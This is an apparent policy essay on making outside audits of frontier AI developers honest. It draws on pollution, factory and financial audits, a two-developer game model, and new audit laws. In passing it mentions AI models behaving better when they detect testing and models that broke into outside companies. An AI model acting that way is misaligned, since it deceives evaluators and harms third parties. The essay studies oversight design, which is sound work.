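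The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions in pollution, and they had the most to lose from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time when it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but less than 10% of the time when a plant was only slightly over. The experiment barely changed how many readings met the standard.

### Why a common pool changes the incentive

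Suppose an auditor charges a plant 1,000 for an audit, spends 500 of it on measurements, and hopes for eight more years of similar work, worth 4,000 in profit. The plant is over the limit, would drop any auditor who reported this, and offers a bribe of 200 for a clean report. Inventing the readings would also save the auditor the 500.

| Arrangement | Gain from a false report | Expected loss from a false report |
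|---|---|---|
| The plant hires and pays | 4,700: future work, saved costs and the bribe | None |
| A pool pays, with random assignment | 700: saved costs and the bribe | None |
| The same pool, with a 20% chance of a repeat reading | 700 | 800: a 20% chance of losing future work worth 4,000 |

The pool removes most of the temptation, because future work no longer depends on pleasing the plant. But the auditor can still take the fee and make up the numbers. Repeat readings make that unprofitable on average in this example, though they would not be enough on their own. If the plant still hired the auditor, an expected loss of 800 would not outweigh a gain of 4,700.

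Duflo and colleagues tested their changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. The pollution levels auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus helped, although the researchers had not randomised its timing.

A more recent behavioural experiment, *Selection, Payment, and Information Assessment in Social Audits*, separates choosing an auditor from paying one. Participants playing auditors were more lenient when the supplier both chose and paid them, especially when the evidence suggested bad practices. They weren't more lenient when the supplier only paid them. The results suggest that the lenient participants were returning a favour, and they did not seem to have persuaded themselves that the supplier was good.

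If that holds outside the laboratory, AI developers could keep paying for audits as long as someone else chose the auditor. Gujarat adopted roughly this arrangement in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment but leave the details of audit fees to guidelines.

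### Could anyone recheck an AI audit?

Random assignment is easier when there are many auditors. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, while frontier AI has only a handful of capable evaluators, and they have different specialities. A purely random draw might send biologists to inspect a system for monitoring AI agents. An assigning body could instead draw from the two or three organisations qualified for each subject, which would still stop the developer from choosing its own auditor.

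The assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex work such as financial auditing, because an auditor needs time to learn a client's books. A frontier developer's training methods and internal systems are at least as hard to learn, and they change faster.

Repeat readings are harder to copy for AI. Pollution has agreed units, standard procedures and a legal limit, so two honest teams should get similar results at the same chimney. There is no such measure for the chance that a new model will contribute to a catastrophe. If METR called that risk low and another evaluator called it moderate, an overseer couldn't tell whether METR had been lenient or the other team too cautious.

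An overseer could still recheck the parts of an AI audit that have clear answers. A second team could rerun a sample of the capability tests, confirm that a filter was switched on, or count the unreviewed safety alerts. The accuracy bonus could depend on these checks, though auditors might then neglect the questions that don't earn a bonus.

Duflo and colleagues also mention a theoretical scheme in which the overseer secretly changes something and sees whether the auditor reports it. They considered repeat readings a good substitute in Gujarat, but planting a known fault may suit AI better. An overseer could hide a harmful behaviour in a test model, or remove a week of entries from a copy of the monitoring records, and give the altered version to the auditors without telling them about the change. This would test the auditors' skill and honesty without anyone needing to agree on the model's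 overall risk. It would be a weaker test of whether they could find a fault that nobody had imagined.

Even honest AI audits might not change behaviour the way honest audits did in Gujarat. Plant operators there knew that the reports went to a regulator that could shut their plants down, whereas an AI developer with a bad report mostly has to worry about its reputation and customers.

### What makes a factory auditor report more?

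Clothing, electronics and toy brands commonly use outside auditors to check whether their suppliers follow rules on wages, child labour and workplace safety. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 of these audits, which one large auditing company carried out at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. They compared audits of the same factory so that permanent differences between factories would not distort the results. Auditors reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

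| Feature of the audit | Difference in violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, instead of the brand | 8% fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | About 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| One more training course completed by the best-trained member | About 2% more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
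| The audit was unannounced | No clear difference |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, but each extra year of experience added fewer than the last. A longer list of violations is a reasonable sign of a better audit, because auditors under pressure from a factory have more reason to leave out a real violation than to invent one. It isn't proof, because nobody repeated these audits to see which were right.

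The payment effect amounts to about half a violation per audit, which is much less dramatic than the false readings in Gujarat. The brands may have limited the damage, since they were important customers of the auditing company and had a reason to want the truth. But an average can hide a serious omission, because leaving out a locked fire exit lowers the count by only one. Auditors told Human Rights Watch about requests to delete findings, or to pass on the more serious ones orally or in separate emails rather than in the report.

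The finding about repeat visits is a reason to bring some new people into each AI audit. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, and its staff may have become used to the company's way of arguing. But a 4% drop is too small to justify replacing the whole team and losing what it has learned. METR could keep half the team and replace the rest.

The training result suggests that evaluators need practical lessons in auditing more than further degrees. The factory auditors' courses covered skills such as spotting manipulated payroll records. An AI auditor could learn how a company might select flattering test results, or how a model might behave better when it detects that it is being tested.

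The researchers' interviews suggest that male and female teams may have differed because women working in the factories spoke more openly to female auditors. AI evaluators also depend on what employees tell them. A team of only safety researchers may get along well with a developer's safety staff but learn less from its security engineers.

#### Buyers' auditors and remote audits

Some brands send their own employees to inspect suppliers. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) found that one global clothing brand's auditors recorded more violations than outside firms did. The outside firms did better when the brand's staff also audited factories in the same market, or when the brand rotated the firms.

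The brand's auditors worked for the customer, so this doesn't mean that AI developers should audit themselves. The closest equivalent would be a bank or a government department that sent its own experts to examine a developer before buying its model. Such a customer would have a direct interest in finding faults. It could also check whether the developer's usual auditor had missed anything.

A customer also needs influence to get the faults fixed. Palmarozzo found that factories were more likely to correct violations when the brand auditing them bought a large share of their output and had other suppliers to choose from. Very few customers have that much influence over a frontier developer. A government with a large contract might have nearly as much, as might a group of banks that agreed to demand the same repair.

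Palmarozzo's work also gives some support to placing AI evaluators inside companies. In audits of management systems, which mostly check whether a company follows proper procedures, remote auditors recorded fewer violations than auditors who visited in person. The gap was smaller for teams that had previously made more site visits. An evaluator can probably test a model's answers just as well remotely, but may find it harder to notice that staff don't follow the written procedure.

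### Did naming face-analysis companies work?

Auditors can sometimes test a company's product without its permission. In 2017, the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The products made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. The researchers sent the results to the companies in December and publicly named the companies the following February.

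*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos, two companies the original audit had not named. In the table, the gap is the highest group error rate minus the lowest. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Company | Named in the original audit? | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
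|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1 | 4.4 | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2 | 0.5 | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 9.9 | 1.6 | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6 | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7 | Not tested | 31.4 |

All three named companies released new versions. IBM released its version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about 190 days. The error rate for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

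The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is suggestive but imperfect. Nobody had tested those two companies' products in 2017, so they might have been improving too, and the researchers had not chosen at random which companies to name. But the named companies' improvements were large and quick, and both IBM and Microsoft referred to the audit when they announced their updates, so it very probably influenced them.

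The repairs were also narrow. Fixing the task tested in a public audit doesn't necessarily fix related tasks. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms on one such task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

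Even a simple error rate was open to dispute. IBM reported that its new version misclassified about 3.5% of darker-skinned women, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. The repeat audit found 17%. Both figures could be correct, but a customer who needed an answer for every photograph would care about the audit's figure.

These products are now outdated, and they were much simpler than a chatbot. A similar public audit could still work for generative AI when the harm appears in answers that any customer can get, such as dangerous medical advice. It would reveal little about how a developer uses an unreleased model. A fair repeat test would also need new, unpublished questions.

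No one seems to have done an equivalent study of generative AI yet, testing named and unnamed products before and after a public audit. It would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could test ten chatbots, publish the results for five chosen at random, and test all ten again six months later. They would have to tell every company about any fault that could seriously hurt someone, so the experiment would suit lesser faults, such as invented legal citations.

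### Enron, Wirecard and the Boeing 737 MAX

Financial auditing has failed badly despite having much stricter rules than AI auditing. Before the American energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million a year, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue but was a huge client for the Houston office that handled the account, so the people closest to the audit had far more to lose than the firm as a whole.

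An AI evaluator could have the same problem even if no single developer provides much of its income, because a team embedded at one company depends on that company for access. Someone senior from outside the team should therefore approve its conclusions.

Duflo and colleagues note that after Enron, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 put auditors of public companies in the United States under a new nonprofit overseer and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audit. Three former heads of the securities regulator also wanted companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. Companies still hire and pay their own auditors.

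Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion on its books probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. Wirecard's prestige may have made EY less suspicious. The clearer failure was that EY relied for several years on documents from Wirecard and a trustee to verify money supposedly held in Singapore, without getting confirmation directly from the bank.

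This lesson applies quite well to AI. An auditor who wants to know how much computing power a developer used for training should ask the cloud provider as well as the developer. But often nobody outside the developer has the relevant record. For example, only the developer may know which behaviour it penalised during training.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong when a regulator delegates too much to the company it oversees. American law lets the aviation regulator authorise a manufacturer's employees to certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf. Boeing added software that could automatically push the plane's nose down, and later in development made it more powerful. Key officials at the regulator didn't know about the change. The software, acting on faulty readings from a single sensor, contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people.

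Some delegation is unavoidable, because AI developers know their models best, just as Boeing's engineers understood the plane better than the regulator did. But an auditor can decide which tests to repeat independently, and can require the developer to report any change made to a system after the review. Boeing's regulator could draw on decades of flights and accidents to learn how often a part fails, while an auditor of a new kind of model has much less history for judging which of the developer's assumptions most need checking.

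## Can these safeguards work without law behind them?

Legal power doesn't guarantee a good check. Boeing's regulator could have refused to certify the 737 MAX, but it missed a dangerous change to the plane. Without a law, though, a developer can decide whether to have an outside check at all. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of the largest developers, but the audits don't start until 2028. Until then, METR and Apollo can work inside American AI companies only as long as the companies agree.

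### What consent can't guarantee

A developer that has invited evaluators in can ask them to leave or choose not to tell them about a problem. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, point out that the public learned of last summer's hacking incidents because the companies chose to disclose them. Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into three outside companies only months later, when it reviewed its records after OpenAI's announcement. If Anthropic had not disclosed the break-ins, no outside institution would have been responsible for uncovering them.

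The best argument for voluntary access is that it is fast. METR's team was working inside Anthropic 33 days after Amodei promised to let evaluators in, while Illinois gave companies almost 18 months between the signing of its law and the first compulsory audit. During those months, access that a company might later withdraw is much better than none. But it is a poor long-term arrangement, because evaluators always risk losing access if they are blunt.

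Voluntary checks also tend to attract the companies that need them least. Anthropic and OpenAI have embedded evaluators, but there is little sign that xAI or Meta do. Outsiders are therefore less likely to find out if xAI or Meta is careless, though this doesn't show that either is. Defenders of voluntary checks reply that customers and insurers can make staying out expensive, which is true only under some conditions.

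A weak audit, whether voluntary or required by law, may be worse than none if it leads customers to stop asking questions. When the law requires weak audits, legislators are slow to correct them. An audit law passed by Congress in 2023 would probably have required tests of finished models just before release, which METR and Apollo later argued was too late. Evaluators learned this by doing the work, and could change their methods without waiting for a vote. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's AI safety law in December 2025, she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Voluntary audits can supply some of those specifics and draw on expertise that most governments lack.

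The hardest objection to answer is that no outsider can stop a release. The threat of a lawsuit is a partial answer. If an evaluator warns that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and the company launches it anyway, an injured customer's lawyer would want to show a jury that warning. This could deter a company from ignoring warnings about harms it would have to pay for. Lawsuits do much less to prevent a catastrophe, because they come afterwards and no company can pay for damage greater than its own worth. Some companies might even decide not to commission an audit for fear of creating evidence against themselves.

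### When would two rivals both agree to an audit?

A simple model of two equally sized developers shows when commercial pressure can replace a legal duty. In this model, an audit costs a developer $10 million a year in fees, staff time and delay, and prevents accidents that would have cost the two companies a combined $16 million a year in lost trust. The public blames AI companies in general for accidents, so each developer saves $8 million a year, whichever of them paid for the audit.

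If customers ignore audits, a developer that gets audited when its rival does not spends 10 to save 8, so it loses 2. If its rival is already audited, the developer gains 8 without an audit of its own but only 6 with one. Skipping the audit is better in both cases, so neither company gets one, even though both would gain 6 if both did.

In the table, customers ignore audits except in the second row. Only audited developers can bid for the government contracts, and they share a contract equally if both qualify.

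| Situation | Both audited | One audited: its result, and its rival's | Neither audited | Who joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers ignore audits | 6 each | −2 and 8 | 0 each | Neither |
| An audited developer takes business worth 5 from an unaudited rival | 6 each | 3 and 3 | 0 each | Both |
| Government contract worth 3 | 7.5 each | 1 and 8 | 0 each | One |
| Government contract worth 6 | 9 each | 4 and 8 | 0 each | Both |
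| Insurers cut an audited developer's premium by 3 | 9 each | 1 and 8 | 0 each | Both |

An audit costs a developer 2 more than its own share of the benefit, so somebody else has to make up the difference. Customers do this if they move business worth more than 2 to an audited developer. In general, if an audit costs *c*, gives the developer a private benefit of *b* and earns it a customer reward of *r*, both developers join when *r* is greater than *c* − *b*, and neither joins when *r* is less than *c* − *b*.

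A small government contract that requires an audit may bring in only one of the two developers. If the contract is worth 3, the first developer to be audited wins all of it and, after covering its shortfall of 2, ends up 1 ahead. The second would win only half the contract, or 1.5, which doesn't cover its own shortfall of 2, so it stays out. In practice, the developer that stays out might well be the one with more to hide. The contract has to be worth more than 4 to bring in both. If the developers expect the government to drop the requirement when nobody qualifies, a contract worth 3 won't attract even one.

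Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong requirements for health and defence. The model suggests that governments should spread the requirement over many contracts, so that a second or third developer still has contracts to win.

An insurance discount has an advantage over a contract because it doesn't shrink when a rival qualifies. Any discount above 2 leads both developers to participate. But a discount gives no incentive to a company that pays its own claims, as OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered doing.

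The model so far includes only good audits. Suppose developers can also buy a soft audit that costs 1 and prevents no accidents, and customers can't tell the two kinds apart. In the second row of the table, switching to the soft audit saves a developer 9 and adds 8 to its accident costs, so both developers switch. Each ends up 1 worse off than if neither had been audited, and customers feel safer than they are. Commercial pressure therefore works only if somebody tells buyers which audits to trust.

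The numbers are invented, and real developers differ in size and in how much they care about safety. Still, the model helps explain why Brundage and colleagues want both more demand for audits and supervision of auditors.

### What current law requires

Most existing laws require developers to disclose any outside review of their systems but don't require them to allow one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) says that the California and New York laws and parts of the European Union's AI Act generally require companies to assess and disclose their risks, and that Illinois adds independent verification.

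| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Outside review |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | In use, but companies choose whether to sign | Expected of signatories, with "appropriate" access |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Disclosure only |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | Yearly audit required from 2028 |
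| New York bill on third-party verification | Introduced in July 2026 | Would require yearly verification |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July 2026; not law | Would require yearly audits, and licensed verifiers for the largest developers |

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and safeguards. When they release a model, they must also report how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that barely involved them would mainly have to disclose that fact. DWT reports that New York amended the act to align it with California's.

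MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's original bill would have required large developers to hire auditors, and that California's policy working group had recommended third-party audits. Neither proposal became part of the state's final law.

The EU code is more demanding on paper. Charnock and colleagues explain that signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to a model, information about it and time to test it. But "appropriate" can mean current best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues match these to three levels, from black-box access with minimal information to white-box access with comprehensive information, and think the lowest might suit a minor update. Because the code doesn't say when each level is necessary, a company might choose the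 lowest for a major new model too.

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits by law. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the state's act covers developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The auditor must report whether the company has substantially complied and explain each deviation. A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage lets the developer choose and pay the auditor but bars either from having a financial interest in the other. That clearly rules out shareholdings, but it is less clear whether it rules out a business partnership like Accenture's with Anthropic.

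The audit also has a familiar limit, because it will check companies against their own standards, as *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) notes.

Illinois's fines are small too, at up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit with moderate assurance costs at least $1 million, before counting any delay. A developer that cared only about money might skip the first audit and pay the fine, though it would also lose customers and goodwill by openly breaking the law.

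Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. This would be a good use of voluntary audits in 2027, especially if companies published what went wrong.

A bill before the New York State Assembly (2026) deals better with secrecy. The verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary of the verifier's report. The verifier would also have to check whether the developer's redactions were lawful and whether the developer's public statements about risk matched the findings. A verifier with those duties would probably have questioned how Anthropic's August risk report described the company's research speed-up to the public. Until 2029, developers could pick any verifier without a financial stake in them. After that, they could pick only one accredited by the state. The delay gives the profession time to grow.

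### The FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers

The most ambitious American proposal is the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced it with four colleagues on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to House committees the same day. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

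The bill has two kinds of outside check. Any developer that has had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the past three years would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework. Those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also have to hire an "independent verification organization", licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework is good enough. The process would run as follows:

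1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier how it will fix any problems.
3. The verifier has another seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.
4. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

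The Secretary could then suspend the model's release, its development or its use inside the company. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. Ignoring an order could cost up to $10 million a day. The verifier still couldn't stop a release itself, but it could take its warning to the Secretary, who would have that power.

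The bill therefore answers most objections to voluntary checks. Developers couldn't opt out or withdraw access, and they couldn't edit or block the report before the government saw it. Skipping the assessment could cost a developer up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, a much stronger deterrent than Illinois's fines.

The bill does less to prevent weak audits. The verifier must decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and there is no agreed way to measure either. The developer still chooses its verifier. Licensing alone may not fix this, since Gujarat's pollution auditors filed false reports even though they could lose their certificates for it. More promisingly, the government could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce a verifier's findings. The bill would be stronger if the government also assigned the verifiers.

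Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight would begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of each decision. This worry is sensible, because if nobody wrote down in March why a launch went ahead, a verifier who asks in September will have to rely on what people remember or choose to say.

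If the bill became law on 1 January 2027 and the government took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, the largest developers wouldn't have to hire a verifier until about mid-2028 at the earliest. Meanwhile, the bill would prevent states from imposing their own requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors' summary names the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what this clause targets.

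### Who can sue an evaluator?

An evaluator that approves a model could be sued for an enormous sum if the model later contributes to a disaster. The FRONTIER Act defines property damage above $1 billion as catastrophic, a threshold about 14 times what the evaluator METR raised in its record fundraising. Few small organisations would accept that risk, so evaluators probably need some legal protection.

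The bill's protection is very broad, however. A licensed verifier would be immune from claims over catastrophic harm from a model it had assessed. The only exception would be wilful misconduct that causes death or serious physical injury, which the victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Suppose a verifier skips the monitoring records because it is short of time, and hackers then use the model to cause $2 billion of damage to a bank's systems. The bank couldn't sue the verifier for carelessness. It couldn't sue even if the verifier had lied, because nobody was physically hurt. The government could still revoke the verifier's licence.

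Immunity for verifiers could also indirectly protect a negligent developer. The developer would show the court its favourable report to prove it had taken reasonable care. If the court agreed, the bank would recover nothing from either the developer or the verifier. Brundage and colleagues call for legal safe harbours that avoid this kind of "liability gap" and protect only auditors who follow established best practices. The FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws, which presumably include negligence law, so the bank could still sue the developer. A better rule would protect verifiers from liability for honest mistakes but not for recklessness or lies, and would state that a clean report doesn't settle whether the developer took reasonable care.

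Researchers who test a chatbot without an invitation may violate the company's terms of use if they break its safeguards to show that they are weak, and a licensed verifier's immunity wouldn't help them. Developers could fix much of this themselves by promising not to ban or sue researchers who report flaws privately and follow published rules.

Any such safe harbour should block claims by the developer whose product the researcher tested, but not claims by bystanders. A law that protected all "good-faith safety testing" from lawsuits might have shielded OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face, which never agreed to take part in the test that led to the attack.

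Employees who talk to evaluators need protection too. Illinois's act forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who disclose violations of the act. An engineer who suspects that a monitor is unreliable may not know whether the act protects reporting that suspicion.

### Should voluntary checks lead to law?

President Trump wants AI companies to police themselves and is the most prominent person to argue that voluntary checks are enough. Mollenkamp, who covers Congress, reported that Obernolte and Trahan released a draft AI law only days after Trump's June order on voluntary model reviews, so at least some members of his party wanted more. Trump's position would be more convincing if customers could recognise good audits and already rewarded them, but there is little sign of either yet.

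Amodei treats voluntary checks as a bridge to law, since he has proposed principles for legislation alongside Anthropic's own steps. This fits the evidence on speed. But a company can support legislation in principle for years while finding fault with each bill. Anthropic could address this concern by backing a specific audit requirement with a set date.

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors to work under a public overseer modelled on the board that inspects American financial auditors. They mainly propose to encourage audits through purchasing rules and insurance, whereas the FRONTIER Act would make them compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation traces the bill's approach to a 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic's Jack Clark for "regulatory markets", in which governments set the goals and licensed private regulators compete to meet them. Freedman and Hadfield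 expect such a market to draw engineers and auditors out of the AI companies and to give insurers evidence for pricing catastrophic risk. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes this model, so he has an interest in its success. The public supervisor is especially important because competition could also reward the most lenient verifier, as the soft audits in the two-developer model show.

Gyges comes closest to calling voluntary checks a distraction from regulation, writing that Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators looks like an attempt to evade oversight. The failure of audit requirements in California and New York fits that suspicion, but there is no evidence that voluntary audits caused it. Illinois passed its law after METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for months, and METR's November findings led to new calls for regulation. Critics would have a much stronger case if a developer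 cited its embedded evaluators as a reason to vote down an audit law.
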